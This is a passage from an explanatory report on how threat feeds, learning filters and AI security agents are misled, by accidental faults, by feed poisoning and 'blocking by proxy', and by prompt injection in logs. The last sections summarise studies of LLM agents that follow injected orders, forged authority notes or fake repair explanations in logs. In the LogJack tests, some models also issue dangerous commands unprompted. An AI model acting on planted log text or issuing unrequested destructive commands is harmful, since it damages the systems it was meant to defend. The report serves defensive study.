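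The providers' filters worked as designed and blocked exactly what the list contained. In the same incident, they also blocked addresses belonging to Imperva, a company that protects websites. On another occasion, the list included the address of a provider's own notice page, which tells users why they can't reach a site. AGCOM is the Italian regulator responsible for the system. Elisa Giomi, a member of its board, proposed suspending the system after the Google Drive incident, but the rest of the board outvoted her.

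### All threats from one Google address

On 17 November 2026, ThreatCast, a service that monitors attacks on mobile apps, began to show every threat as coming from a single IP address owned by Google. Pingoru's *ThreatCast reports all threats as coming from a Google owned IP address* (2026) reproduces the status notices from Guardsquare, which makes ThreatCast. Customers reported the fault, and Guardsquare opened an incident at 07:00 UTC. It had identified the cause by 07:05 but did not state it in the notices. A common cause of this kind of error is recording the address of a server that relays the reports instead of that of the phone that sent them.

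ThreatCast monitors attacks, and the notices mention no blocked traffic. But a filtering agent reading the same data could have blocked a legitimate service and let the attackers through, because it would have found overwhelming evidence against one Google address and none against the addresses the attacks really came from. Rules that give a source more influence when it reports more sightings would have made the agent even more confident in the mistake.

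### What failed, and how long it took to fix

The table groups the main cases by whether the problem was the source's content, format, availability or age. For the blocklists, "age" means that mail servers kept using a list after it had closed or its domain had expired.

| Case | What failed | Result | Time to detect | Time to undo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloudflare, new proxy | Format | Failed closed | 3 minutes | About 3 hours |
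| Cloudflare, old proxy | Format | Silent error, wrong blocks | Not published | About 3 hours |
| Cloudflare, mail filter | Availability | Failed open in part | Not published | Under 6 hours |
| CrowdStrike | Format | Computers crashed | Under 78 minutes | Days for some computers |
| ORDB, timing out | Availability | Failed open | Up to 15 months | Not published |
| ORDB, listing everyone | Age | Silent error, all mail refused | Within a day | About a day at one provider |
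| AHBL, in a scoring filter | Age | Silent error, slightly higher scores | Possibly never | Until someone removes the list |
| SpamCop | Age | Silent error, all mail refused | Within about a day | About a day |
| Google Drive | Content | Silent error, wrong block | Within hours | Over 12 hours for some users |
| ThreatCast | Content | Silent error, no known blocks | Not published | Cause identified in 5 minutes |

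Most of these agents received data that looked valid. SpamCop's domain returned an address, as it would for a listed sender, and the Google Drive report was a valid entry in a working list. An administrator can configure an agent to fail open or fail closed, but the setting takes effect only if the software recognises that something is wrong, so it would have made no difference to the mail servers that used SpamCop. It could have helped with Cloudflare's new proxy, which detected that the file was too long and then crashed.

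People noticed wrong blocks much faster than wrong releases, and ORDB is the clearest example. The time needed to undo a fault depended more on how many people had to act. Cloudflare could correct its own network in minutes once it knew the cause, while correcting a Piracy Shield fault depended on many separate providers.

When an agent recognises a fault, whether it should fail open or closed depends on the traffic. In the earlier example, blocking on feed A caused 64,950 points of harm. If that feed becomes unavailable, failing open causes 100,000 points and failing closed causes 990,000, one for each harmless connection. Failing open is better here unless a missed attack does more than 99 times as much harm as a wrong block. This calculation assumes that the share of hostile traffic stays the same during the fault, which may not be true if attackers find out that the filter is down. A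 guard between a secret network and a public one should fail closed, because leaking a file is irreversible, while delaying one only means that someone has to resend it.

### How often does this happen?

Published incidents can't show what typically happens when a source is wrong by accident. Incidents become public mostly when many people lose service at once or when a company chooses to explain itself, so large failures and wrong blocks are overrepresented. The Rspamd case is public only because one administrator noticed more phishing and asked about it on a forum. Other filters may have had the same problem without anyone noticing.

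The accounts also leave out how often the sources worked. Cloudflare generated a file every five minutes, or about 105,000 a year, so if one in 100,000 were bad, it could expect about one bad file a year. The company had gone more than six years without an outage that stopped most of its core traffic, but its account doesn't include how many smaller faults the file had caused or how long the company had been building it this way.

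Even a known average outage rate could be misleading. Cloudflare had another outage 17 days after the November one, which sysdesign-wiki traces to a different change that also reached the whole network at once. If such outages happened independently, once every six years on average, the chance of a second within 17 days would be less than 1%. But these were not independent, because Cloudflare had not yet finished changing how it distributed updates.

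The number of people affected is just as uncertain. AHBL published the addresses of servers that were still querying it, but a query doesn't show whether the server refused mail because of the reply, added a fraction of a point to a spam score, or ignored it. Cloudflare hasn't published how many visitors its old proxy wrongly blocked. Measuring a source's error rate would require a record of every update over some period and an independent check of each one, and none of these accounts includes that.

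## How can an attacker corrupt the feeds an agent reads?

An attacker who poisons a threat feed wants either to get an innocent party blocked, which requires adding an entry to a blocklist, or to get hostile traffic released. For the latter, the attacker has to keep an entry off the list, persuade the operator to delete it, or raise a hostile domain's standing in a source that agents treat as a sign of safety.

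An attacker can achieve either aim without breaking into anyone's computers. Feed operators accept reports from many sensors, customers and volunteers, and most mail blocklists let the owner of a listed address ask for early removal. Stricter removal rules would keep more spammers on the lists, but would also keep innocent senders there longer. In *HADES Attack*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) studied 29 mail blocklist providers and found three that charge for early removal, up to $500.

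### From a false report to a blocked address

A false report usually passes through four stages before it blocks anyone, and someone could check it at each stage:

1. At collection, a sensor, customer or volunteer reports bad behaviour. The collector has the raw evidence and can check whether the accused address really sent the traffic.
2. At aggregation, a feed operator merges the reports and decides what to list. The operator can compare reports with each other and with an allowlist, but may have only the collectors' conclusions.
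3. At distribution, the feed goes to customers and to other feeds, whose operators can check new entries before passing them on. *Challenges and Opportunities of Blockchain for Cyber Threat Intelligence Sharing* (2022) points out that shared data can include detection rules that customers load automatically, so a false report may arrive as a working rule.
4. At the automatic rule, the customer's agent blocks the address. The customer can check whether its own staff deal with that address every day, which nobody earlier in the chain is likely to know.

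The customer knows best how much harm a wrong block would do, but has the least evidence about whether the report is true. Everyone after the collector can assume that somebody else has already checked the report.

*‘Data Poisoning’*, by Mahlangu, January and colleagues at South Africa's Council for Scientific and Industrial Research, describes further weak points in the platforms that collect and merge threat data. Platforms draw on so many sources that validating them all is almost impossible. Many also leave their training data unprotected, so someone with access could relabel malware as clean. The team reviewed research from 2018 or earlier and found no method for protecting data after a platform has cleaned it. An entry inserted after cleaning would look as if it had passed every check.

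Their own design adds this protection but assumes that the original sources are trustworthy. They concede that the situation "changes completely" if poisoned data imitates trusted data. The design could therefore stop someone who tampers with the platform, but not someone who sends it a convincing false report.

### Blocking by proxy

In a column for Dark Reading, the analyst Wendy Nather predicted a new form of harassment that she called "blacklisting by proxy". An attacker would make a victim look malicious to the feeds, and the feeds' subscribers would then cut the victim off. The victim would have to clear its name with each supplier in turn.

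Li, Lu and colleagues tested the attack on mail blocklists, using only their own harmless servers. Fourteen of the 29 providers, including Spamhaus, listed the servers. The fastest listing took three minutes, and none took longer than 24 hours. Most entries stayed for 7 to 30 days. The attack exploits the way operators collect evidence. For example, three providers listed domains that the researchers had merely forged as the sender. Better checks at the first two stages could have prevented the attack.

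A single blocklist entry can do a lot of damage because many domains use the same blocklist provider. The researchers examined 190 million bounce messages, which mail servers send when they refuse mail, and found more than 307,000 domains that used a blocklist. About 90% of these domains used Spamhaus, and about 95% relied on only one provider. In a separate test of 15 popular mail services, seven refused more than 99% of the mail from a server that Spamhaus had listed.

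The experiment doesn't directly show that an attacker could get a large company listed, because the researchers attacked nobody else. But they monitored about 51,000 outgoing mail servers of popular domains for two months, and found 77% on at least one blocklist and 17% on Spamhaus's. No allowlist had prevented these listings, whatever their cause. A company with thousands of mail servers would hardly notice losing a few, but about half of the popular domains had fewer than 20, so an attacker might get most of such a domain's servers listed.

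Five of the 14 providers acknowledged the problem. One promised a fix, two said defences would be difficult because of the cost, and two said the attack didn't affect them much. Li, Lu and colleagues suggest that some providers see refusing mail as the mail server's decision, and so have little reason to spend money on preventing manipulation. Lewis and Sergeant similarly advise that responsibility stays with the postmaster.

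### When one report looks like several

Requiring several feeds to agree doesn't help if they all copied the same false report, as the example of feeds A and B showed. If three feeds of that quality list an address, an agent that doesn't know about the copying will calculate that the address is 99.98% likely to be hostile, when the correct figure is 45%.

Galloway, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Actively Understanding the Dynamics and Risks of the Threat Intelligence Ecosystem*, traced how far a single report can travel. They wrote harmless programs that behaved suspiciously and submitted one to each of 30 security companies. Whenever a program ran, it contacted a domain name with a unique label, so the researchers could follow it from one company to the next. Of the 30 programs, 21 ran at least once. Those 21 and the copies they produced ran 1,033 times in total, on systems belonging to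 at most about 62 organisations. Much of the sharing went through four central companies. The researchers warn that such resharing can create an "illusion of consensus".

They repeated the experiment twice with modified programs, using nine domains in all. DNS services or public lists blocked five of the domains within two days, and the registrar suspended six after 8 to 11 days. In the last round, the program was an ordinary copy of the compression tool WinRAR in an encrypted wrapper. Between 31 and 40 of VirusTotal's 72 detection engines flagged it, and the registrar suspended all three domains the program contacted. The suspicion was understandable because malware often uses such wrappers, but a suspicious program is weak evidence against the owner of a domain it contacts.

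These blocks didn't depend on a false consensus, since each domain's web addresses had only one to five detections on VirusTotal. The researchers found no correlation between the number of detections and later blocking, but with nine domains they could have found only a very strong one. An agent that required three detections would have ignored seven of the nine, so requiring agreement can help even when feeds copy each other.

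### Weakening a true warning

An attacker who wants hostile traffic released can also try to discredit a correct report. *Preventing Poisoning Attacks on AI based Threat Intelligence Systems* (2018) warns that contradictory reports can lower a system's confidence in a real threat. Under Jøsang's formula, for example, eight reports that an address is hostile give a belief of 0.8 (8/10). Adding ten false reports that it is harmless reduces the belief to 0.4 (8/20), which could be enough for the agent to release the traffic.

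This works only on systems that count denials as evidence. An ordinary blocklist doesn't, although a dishonest removal request can have a similar effect. *Challenges and Opportunities of Blockchain for Cyber Threat Intelligence Sharing* describes another possible attack, "Denial-of-Intelligence", in which an attacker floods a platform with false reports and real warnings could get lost among them. The paper gives no evidence that attackers have done this.

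### Fabricated threat reports

Many systems extract threat data from ordinary text, such as blog posts and social media. In 2021, Priyanka Ranade and colleagues trained GPT-2, an early language model, to write fake threat reports. They used the fakes to poison a system that extracts facts from such reports, according to the survey *NLP-Based Techniques for Cyber Threat Intelligence* (2023).

*False Alarms, Real Damage* (Shafee, Bessani and Ferreira, 2025) tested an early step in these systems, where a classifier decides whether a text is about security. The researchers had GPT-4o rewrite 11,074 real security posts from Twitter so that they still looked like warnings but no longer concerned security. One example announces a "Remote Configuration Expansion (RCE) Module", whereas in real warnings RCE stands for remote code execution, a serious type of flaw. After three specialists removed 1,340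 unconvincing texts, the researchers gave the rest to a specialised classifier and to general language models. They also tried the method on passages from published threat reports. The table shows how often each classifier accepted the false text as security news.

| What the false text imitated | Specialised classifier | GPT-4o | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter posts | 97% | 75% | 68% |
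| Passages from threat reports | 97% | 81% | 74% |
| Longer passages only | 96% | 76% | 69% |

The 97% for Twitter posts excludes the texts that the specialists removed. If the classifier had rejected all of those, its acceptance rate would have been 85%. The researchers had also refined their instructions until the specialised classifier accepted most of the results. With the first version of the instructions, it accepted 87% and GPT-4o accepted 51%. Both general models are well behind current ones, which may do better.

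These figures measure entry into the pipeline, not how often the pipeline blocks the wrong things. In the pipeline that Shafee and colleagues describe, analysts still review alerts and score threats before anyone acts on them. The specialists knew that all the texts were fake and judged only the resemblance, so their check did not test whether people would believe the texts.

The classifier's task was to detect whether a text was about security, not whether it was true, so the study counts accepting a false warning about a real product as a correct answer. The researchers made 23,547 such texts by swapping the names of products, organisations and flaws in real posts, and the classifier accepted 82% of them. This result is more relevant than the 97% to an attacker who wants to spread a false claim.

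They also retrained the classifier on the fakes it had accepted, as if analysts had confirmed them all. Its F1 score, which combines accuracy and coverage, was still 0.90 after 4,500 fakes but fell to 0.57 after 9,402. To poison a classifier this way, an attacker would have to keep submitting fakes until analysts had wrongly confirmed thousands of them.

*AuthRank* (2025) tests a later step, in which a language model answers questions from a collection of about 300 excerpts. In each of five cases, ten poisoned passages promoted a wrong answer, for instance that the Russian hacking group Cozy Bear is Chinese. The system ranks sources by credibility and resisted the poisoned passages in most cases. For Cozy Bear it relied on Wikipedia, which anyone can edit, so an attacker might have had more success editing that one page than writing ten passages. A credibility score also doesn't help if someone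 takes over a credible source. *Preventing Poisoning Attacks on AI based Threat Intelligence Systems* mentions one such case, in which a false tweet from the Associated Press's account about explosions at the White House wiped billions off the US stock market.

### Cases outside the laboratory

The clearest real case of blocking by proxy involved Tor, a network that hides its users' locations by passing their traffic through volunteers' servers, called relays. On 20 October 2024, relay operators began to receive complaints, through their hosting companies, that their servers were scanning other machines. *Defending the Tor network* (gus, 2024) reports that an attacker had sent connection requests that falsely listed Tor relays as the sender. Osservatorio Nessuno's *censorship attack against the tor network* (2024) adds that the attacker targeted decoy machines and networks that send complaints,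 some of them automatically.

The people who sent and handled the complaints could have noticed that something was wrong. The accused relays normally pass traffic only within the Tor network, so they had no reason to contact outside machines. Osservatorio Nessuno reports that the complaints described failed logins, but nobody can attempt a login from a forged address because the connection never completes. If the attacker sent only connection requests, the sensors can't have recorded the failed logins described in the complaints.

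Hosting companies nevertheless suspended some accounts, and a few relays went offline temporarily. Tor's users noticed nothing. The Tor community had the source of the spoofed scans shut down on 7 November, with help from GreyNoise, a company that monitors internet scanning. According to a reply in the forum thread *Tor relays source IPs spoofed to mass-scan port 22*, hosting companies would keep processing mistaken complaints for some days. gus infers that the attacker wanted to get the relays onto blocklists. The case confirms that forged evidence got innocent servers cut off, but not that a threat feed listed them.

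KrebsOnSecurity (2025) reported that domains belonging to the Aisuru botnet had spent a week near the top of Cloudflare's ranking of the most requested websites, sometimes above Google and Amazon. The ranking counted DNS lookups, and the botnet's hacked devices made enormous numbers of them. Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, said the attacker was "maybe" trying to influence the ranking, but was also attacking the company's DNS service. Many systems treat a high rank as a sign that a domain is safe, so the botnet's rank could have helped hostile traffic get past filters, though there is no evidence that it did.

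Cloudflare eventually hid the botnet's domains on the ranking's web page, but one was still first in the downloadable file, which a filtering agent would probably have read. The false ranking could also have distorted tests of threat feeds. The 2019 study that put an upper limit on feeds' accuracy counted the addresses of popular websites as wrong entries. The same test, run with this ranking, could have counted a correct entry for the botnet as a mistake.

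Criminals also keep their domains out of feeds by interfering with collection. Galloway, Chang and colleagues searched 90 days of uploads to VirusTotal in 2025 and found 874 files that contained the internet addresses of known analysis systems. Malware uses such lists to recognise an analyst's machine and stop running, so the analyst never sees which servers it would have contacted. In a simulation, this evasion cut the number of companies that received the extracted data by 25%. The resulting feed is incomplete rather than false, but the agent still releases the traffic.

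Shafee and colleagues write that criminals repeatedly claim data breaches and advertise stolen data that turns out to be fake or old, and that news sites and feeds often repeat the claims before anyone verifies them. They say this wastes effort but do not mention wrong blocks.

### Are attacks rare, or do they pass for mistakes?

Shafee and colleagues also write that confirmed poisoning of threat intelligence platforms is "rarely disclosed publicly". This may be because attackers seldom try it, or because their false entries look like ordinary errors. The number of published cases isn't enough to tell which, since five cases could mean five attacks that were all recognised and published, or 500 attacks of which only 1% were.

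Poisoning a feed to get hostile traffic released may well be rare, because attackers have easier options. Feeds miss most hostile addresses, so an attacker can often use a new one. Attackers can also send their traffic through a service that filters already trust. *Parasitizing trust* (Brown, 2026) reports that Cisco researchers saw criminals abuse more than 25 legitimate platforms in a year. This works even when every source is accurate, because the platform's good reputation is correct for most of its traffic.

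The small number of known cases is much weaker evidence that blocking by proxy is rare. Most popular mail servers appear on some blocklist within two months, so a company that finds itself listed has little reason to suspect an attack. It will probably ask for removal, or wait a week or more until the entry expires. The Tor attack came to light because many volunteers publicly compared the complaints they had received and knew that their relays don't make such connections. A firm with one mail server has no similar group to consult. Blocking by proxy could still be rare too, because an attacker might prefer to flood the victim with traffic, which has an immediate and visible effect.

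Few people have closely studied how attackers corrupt feeds. Galloway, Karakolios and colleagues (2024) write in *Practical Attacks against DNS Reputation Systems* that "little is known" about how well such systems withstand attack. The blog post *When compromised data becomes the invisible weapon* describes elaborate poisoning campaigns that last for months or years, but names no incident to support this. Feed operators are better placed to find evidence of attacks because they have the reports behind each entry. If they kept those reports after deleting an entry, they could check whether many of their mistakes concerned the same victim or came from the same contributor, a pattern that accidental errors seldom produce.

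## How can hostile traffic mislead an agent that learns from it or reads it?

An attacker can mislead an agent through the defended network's own logs, without getting false reports into an outside feed, because those logs contain text that the attacker wrote. A web server records the page a visitor requests and the browser name sent with the request, and the visitor controls both. A login system records the username someone typed, even if no such user exists. A spam filter that learns from incoming mail learns partly from messages that spammers wrote. Even when these records accurately show what the system received, they can lead the agent to a wrong decision.

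### Filters that retrain on traffic

New training examples move the boundary that a learning filter draws between harmless and hostile traffic. Take a simplified spam filter that gives each word a score:

score = s / (s + h)

Here s is the share of spam messages that contain the word, and h is the share of harmless messages that do. A score near 1 indicates spam. Suppose the filter has learned from 5,000 spam messages and 5,000 harmless ones, and a supplier's name appears in 1 of the spam messages and 20 of the harmless ones. The name's score is 0.05. An attacker now sends 100 spam messages, each containing thousands of ordinary words and names, including the supplier's. The recipients correctly mark them as spam, and the filter retrains. The name now appears in 101 of 5,100 spam messages, so its score rises to 0.83. For a more common word, which appeared in 10 spam messages and 200 harmless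 ones before the attack, the score rises only from 0.05 to 0.35. The attack therefore works best on words that were rare in the filter's training messages, such as the names of people and firms.

Blaine Nelson and colleagues demonstrated this attack in 2008 on SpamBayes, an open-source spam filter. By controlling only 1% of the training messages and stuffing them with dictionary words, they made the filter block so much harmless mail that it was useless. They also tried a focused version, in which the attacker guesses the wording of one future message, such as a competitor's bid, and sends spam containing those words so that the filter blocks the real message when it arrives. As a defence, they measured how much each new message damaged the filter's accuracy and left the damaging ones out of the training data. This caught the dictionary messages but not the focused ones, which do no measurable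 damage until the targeted message arrives. More careful labelling wouldn't have helped, because the attack messages really were spam.

Simon Chung and Aloysius Mok described a similar weakness in 2006 in systems that write their own blocking rules. Such a system monitors suspicious traffic, extracts a recurring string of characters, and blocks all traffic that contains it. An attacker can deliberately behave suspiciously while sending text that also appears in normal requests. The system then writes a rule that blocks legitimate users. Chung and Mok called this an "allergy attack". It has the same effect as blocking by proxy but doesn't require a threat feed.

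Anomaly detectors learn only what normal traffic looks like and flag whatever is too different. In 2010, Marius Kloft and Pavel Laskov worked out how far an attacker can shift what a detector treats as normal. In a simple version of their model, each connection is a point, and the detector flags any point further than a distance r from the centre of the recent traffic. Each accepted point moves the centre towards it by 1/n of the distance between them, where n is the number of connections the detector averages over. Flagged points don't move the centre. The attacker sends points just inside the boundary, and each one moves the centre about r/n in the attacker's chosen direction.

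Normal traffic pulls the centre back. If the centre has already moved a distance D, each normal point returns it by D/n on average. If the attacker supplies a share ν of the traffic, the expected movement per connection is:

(νr − (1 − ν)D) / n

This reaches zero at D = rν/(1 − ν), so the centre settles there however long the attack lasts. An attacker who supplies 10% of the traffic can shift the centre by 11% of r, and one who supplies all of it can shift the centre without limit. For an attack 1.5r from the original centre to be accepted, the attacker has to shift the centre by 0.5r, which takes a third of all traffic. Supplying that much would be difficult at a large mail provider but easy on a quiet web server.

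The calculation assumes that the detector accepts all normal traffic. Once the centre has moved, the detector may flag normal connections on the side it moved away from, and these then stop pulling the centre back. An attacker can also move the centre slowly enough that no single day looks unusual. *Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Defence in Software-Defined Networking* (Han, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2018) lists this as a "boiling frog" attack in its review of earlier work.

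The share of bad data an attacker needs varies widely. To ruin the classifier that Shafee and colleagues tested, an attacker would need thousands of fakes to be wrongly confirmed, while the attack on SpamBayes didn't depend on anyone making a mistake.

### Defenders trained by trial and error

A reinforcement-learning defender observes the network state, acts on it, receives a numerical reward, and learns which actions bring the highest total reward. An attacker who can falsify the observed state or the reward can therefore train it to take the wrong actions.

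Han and colleagues tested both on an emulated network of 32 machines with 48 links. The attacker started with three compromised machines and tried to reach a critical server. At each step, the defender could isolate and patch a machine, reconnect one, move the server elsewhere or do nothing. The defender's reward depended on whether the server survived and on how many clean machines could still reach it. Two agents, one using DDQN and the other A3C, protected the server and saved 21 and 20 machines respectively.

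Han and colleagues then attacked the agents during training. They first reversed the sign of up to 5% of the rewards, choosing the ones that would increase the agent's error most. This delayed learning, sometimes considerably, but the agent still found the best actions. In the second attack, they made one clean machine appear compromised and one compromised machine appear clean at every step. The average number of machines saved fell from 21 to 3.3 for DDQN and from 20 to 4.9 for A3C.

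These results don't prove that false rewards are less dangerous than false observations, because the attacker could change only 5% of the rewards but every observation. The attacker who changed observations also had full access to the model and could choose any machines. When Han and colleagues limited the choice to two machines of each type, the agents still saved less than half as many machines as they did without an attack. Attackers who had no access to the model and practised on one they had trained themselves did almost as well.

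In that limited version, the attacker controlled the machines falsely reported as clean from the start. Malware on a compromised machine may well be able to falsify its reports, so this part of the attack is realistic. The attacker must also raise false alarms about two clean machines, which is harder.

As a defence, Han and colleagues slightly increased the reward whenever a deliberately chosen action turned out well, so that the agent would retain what it had learned. This made training much less vulnerable. They call the result preliminary, and the attacker in the test didn't know about the defence. The experiment also assumed that both sides knew the whole network. A follow-up, *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability in Autonomous Computer Network Defence* (2019), considers attackers who can map only part of it.

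Later work looks at intruders with more access. Molina-Markham, Miniter and colleagues built software for simulating attacks on a defender's training data and observations (*Network Environment Design for Autonomous Cyberdefense*, 2021). Burbano, Sasahara and Cardenas analyse how someone who has partly compromised a defence agent can steer it (*WIP: Steerability of Autonomous Cyber-Defense Agents by Meta-Attackers*, 2025).

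A mathematical guarantee is possible only if the attacker's changes are small. If the changes alter the probability of any set of observations by at most ε, the agent's rate of wrong actions can rise by at most ε. But an attacker who can rewrite all the relevant records can push ε close to 1, and the bound then allows almost any error rate. *Explainable Autonomous Cyber Defense using Adversarial Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that adding a check before disruptive actions can't increase wrong ones on ordinary harmless traffic, but states that this is not a worst-case guarantee if someone manipulates or poisons the data.

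Such defenders can also fail when all their data is true. *Trident* (2026) tested five of them against an attacker that adapts its behaviour, instead of the scripted attacker that comes with the simulator. Four of the tests used CAGE Challenge 4, a simulated company network that deducts points for lost work, unreachable services and successful attacks. One defender's score fell from −202 to −2,084, and on average the four lost about seven times as many points as before. The fifth defender, tested in the CyberWheel simulator, dropped from 4,575 points to 36. The attacker a defender trains against is in effect one of its data sources, and training against a narrow one can leave the defender unable to handle others.

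These are laboratory results, and companies may not yet use reinforcement learning for this purpose. *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures* (2026), an audit of the benchmark, reports no known defender in production that learned its responses this way.

### Instructions hidden in logs

Language models are already in use, and outside attackers can reach them. A model receives its operator's instructions and the log entries as one stream of text, so it has to infer which parts are instructions and which are evidence. In prompt injection, an attacker puts text in the data so that the model will treat it as an instruction. The attacker needs no extra access, because the same web request can carry both the attack and the text meant to hide it.

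Pandey and Bhujang (2026), in *Poisoning the Watchtower*, measured how well this works on GPT-4o mini, a small model that was already old at the time. They generated 200 artificial log entries for each task, 120 of them malicious, and added text to one field of each malicious entry. The text took one of four forms:

- a direct order to ignore earlier instructions
- a false claim of authority, such as a note supposedly from the security team
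- a fake end to the log entry, followed by a forged verdict
- an order that looked like encoded data

The model had to label the entry, summarise it or recommend a response. Pandey and Bhujang ran every combination without a defence and with three simple defences, which gave 48 conditions. One defence put tags around each field and told the model that the contents were untrusted. Another added a filter that removed suspicious keywords. The last kept the tags and restricted the model's output to a few fixed answers. The table shows the average success rate over all attacks and tasks, and the success rate of the most effective attack on each task.

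| Defence | Average | Labels, best attack | Summaries, best attack | Recommendations, best attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.6% | 68% | 96% | 39% |
| Tags | 17.3% | 17% | 75% | 37% |
| Tags and keyword filter | 13.2% | 22% | 35% | 21% |
| Tags and fixed answers | 11.8% | 33% | 38% | 20% |

The average makes all four rows look safer than they are because it includes attacks that rarely worked. Fake encoding failed every time, so a sensible attacker would not use it. Fixed answers have the best average, but they are no better than the keyword filter if the attacker picks the best method for each task.

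The labels matter most for a filtering agent, and tags alone protected them best. False claims of authority succeeded in 33% of cases with fixed answers, compared with 15% with tags alone. Sampling error is unlikely to explain that difference, since each condition had 120 malicious entries. Pandey and Bhujang suggest that fixed answers let a false claim of authority tip more decisions towards "benign".

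Summarising was the most vulnerable task, largely because a summary can mislead without containing anything false. Fake endings worked on 96% of undefended summaries. Those summaries left the attack out, played it down or suggested that nothing needed doing, but none explicitly labelled it harmless, so software that only checks for a wrong verdict would miss them all. This is a particular risk when one agent summarises logs and another decides what to block, because the second agent may never receive the original entry.

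A success rate per log entry doesn't translate directly into a rate of successful break-ins. If a single request can do the damage and 17% of such requests are labeled harmless, an attacker who sends ten has an 84% chance that at least one gets through. If a break-in leaves five log entries and the agent reacts to any of them, the break-in goes unnoticed only if the model mislabels all five. Even at a 68% success rate per entry, the chance of this is about 15%. Both figures assume that the errors are independent, which is doubtful if every entry contains the same text.

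The study covers only wrong releases. It doesn't report how often the defences led the model to flag harmless entries, or whether an attacker could use log text to get an innocent address blocked.

### Do direct orders still work?

Direct orders never changed a label in Pandey and Bhujang's tests, though they had success rates of up to 15% on summaries and 9% on recommendations. By contrast, *SecureCAI* (Ali, Abdullah and colleagues, 2026) had reported a few months earlier that direct injection was the most effective of its six types of attack, with a success rate of 91.6%.

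Much of the contradiction comes from different definitions. *SecureCAI* defines direct injection as an attacker typing into the model's own interface, and draws its examples from a general collection of harmful requests. It treats text hidden in logs as a separate category, with a success rate of 87.3%. The studies also define success differently. Ali, Abdullah and colleagues count any behaviour the attacker wanted, which could include leaking data or rebuilding malware, while Pandey and Bhujang count a malicious entry labelled as harmless.

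That still leaves a gap between the 87.3% and 0% success rates for attacks through text in logs, most likely because of the choice of model. The *SecureCAI* baseline is an unnamed model without safety training, whereas GPT-4o mini was probably trained to resist this kind of instruction. In *SecureCAI*, a general form of safety training cut the success rate of log attacks from 87.3% to 42.7%, which supports this explanation. A company that builds its own filter on a model without safety training could therefore be open to attacks that commercial models now resist.

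Ali, Abdullah and colleagues also trained a model specifically for security work, and the average attack success rate across all six attack types fell from 80.4% to 4.3%. They report 51,750 training pairs and 51,750 test samples. If these were the same examples, the 4.3% partly reflects memorisation. The rate on four attack types that weren't in the training data was 7.9%, which is probably the better guide.

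Old results can also mislead people who build tests. Pandey and Bhujang wrote a simple program that imitated a language model, using success rates from earlier research. The program predicted that direct orders would hide 92% of attacks from an undefended model, but the real figure was zero. An organisation that tests its agent only with direct orders, a well-known attack, would learn very little about its weaknesses.

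### False explanations instead of orders

Attackers can mislead a model without giving it orders. *ALIBI* (2026) describes an attack on language models that analyse suspicious programs. The attacker adds text to the malware that presents it as a legitimate security product and gives innocent reasons for its suspicious functions. The model follows its operator's instructions and analyses the program carefully, but reaches the wrong conclusion. *ALIBI* contrasts this with Skynet, a real malware sample that Check Point Research documented in 2025. Skynet contained a direct order to the analysing model, and the model did not follow it.

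A model can learn never to follow instructions in a log, but it can't ignore all of the log's contents, because it uses them as evidence. To defend against false explanations, it therefore has to assess whether an explanation in the log is true, as with any other source that may be poisoned.

The most thorough test of false explanations involved agents that repair websites. Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues (2026), in *When AIOps Become “AI Oops”*, attacked agents that read a system's logs, diagnose faults and recommend or carry out a repair. Their attack needs only the public website:

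1. The attacker scans the site to find its pages, its forms and the software it uses.
2. The attacker sends faulty requests that contain a made-up explanation for the resulting errors and a harmful "repair", such as going back to an older software version with a known flaw. The site logs the errors together with this text.
3. The errors themselves trigger an alert, which starts the agent. In the experiments, more than 100 errors within a minute were enough.
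4. The agent finds the explanation in the logs and recommends the repair. If someone carries it out, the attacker can exploit the flaw.

The attack succeeded in 90% of 180 trials across three applications, two agent designs and two models. It succeeded less often with the newer model, GPT-4.1 (84%), than with GPT-4o (96%). Ten standard injection phrases all failed, even in the setting where the researchers' attack worked best. In about half of those attempts, the agent recognised that someone was trying to manipulate it.

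Human approval might not have stopped the attack. In one case the agent looked up the exact version of the web server, which the attacker had not mentioned, and added it to the false diagnosis. A reviewer would have found a correct technical detail that outsiders don't normally have, which would have made the whole diagnosis more believable.

Pasquini and colleagues found a defence that stopped every attack in their tests. Before deployment, their software sends a marker string through every page and form it can find, then identifies the fields an outsider can write to by checking where the marker appears in the logs. When the agent later reads the logs, the software replaces the contents of these fields with neutral labels such as "User#12". The same contents always get the same label, so the agent can still tell, for example, that one user caused forty errors.

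They argue that their attack would also work on agents in security operations centers, but they didn't test this. Their defence, which hides the text visitors typed, would probably work less well there. An agent that repairs a website rarely needs that text, but an agent that has to recognise malicious requests often does, because it is the main evidence of the attack. Without it, the agent could still count failed logins from one IP address, but it couldn't recognise a database attack in a URL.

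### Agents that can run commands

When an agent can change a network, its wrong conclusions can directly cause damage. In *LogJack*, Shah (2026) tested eight models that could read cloud logs and issue commands. The logs contained 32 different planted commands, most presented as an official fix for an error, and Shah ran each test five times per model. The software intercepted every command, so none took effect. The table gives the share of tests in which each model issued the planted command word for word, any dangerous command, or a dangerous command after reading harmless logs.

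| Model | Planted command | Any dangerous command | Dangerous command, harmless logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 86.2% | 99.4% | 44% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.8% | 88.1% | 2% |
| GPT-4o | 52.5% | 62.5% | 2% |
| Qwen3 Coder Next | 33.1% | 41.2% | 0% |
| Devstral 2 123B | 15.6% | 57.5% | 4% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 11.9% | 42.5% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.8% | 15.6% | 18% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 19.4% | 0% |

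Claude Sonnet 4.6 never issued a planted command, but it issued a dangerous command of its own in 19.4% of the tests. It issued no dangerous commands on harmless logs, so the planted text probably still influenced it. Claude Opus 4.6 issued dangerous commands about as often on harmless logs as on manipulated ones, which suggests that it readily makes changes in general. Shah identified dangerous commands using an unvalidated list of patterns, so small differences may not mean much.

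Noticing an attack didn't reliably prevent harm either. Sonnet pointed out the manipulation in 72% of tests. Gemini 2.5 Pro once recognised a command as suspicious but removed only the part that would have sent data to an outside address. It issued the rest, which would still have changed a live setting.

Commercial detectors for prompt injection missed almost all of the planted texts. Microsoft's caught one of the 32 and Google's caught none, although both detected the same texts when Shah submitted them without the surrounding log. A much simpler measure, instructing the models to report their findings and not carry out any fixes, worked better. Seven of the eight models then issued the planted command in fewer than 2% of tests, but Llama still did so in 30%. A filtering agent can't fully adopt this measure because it has to act on what it finds.

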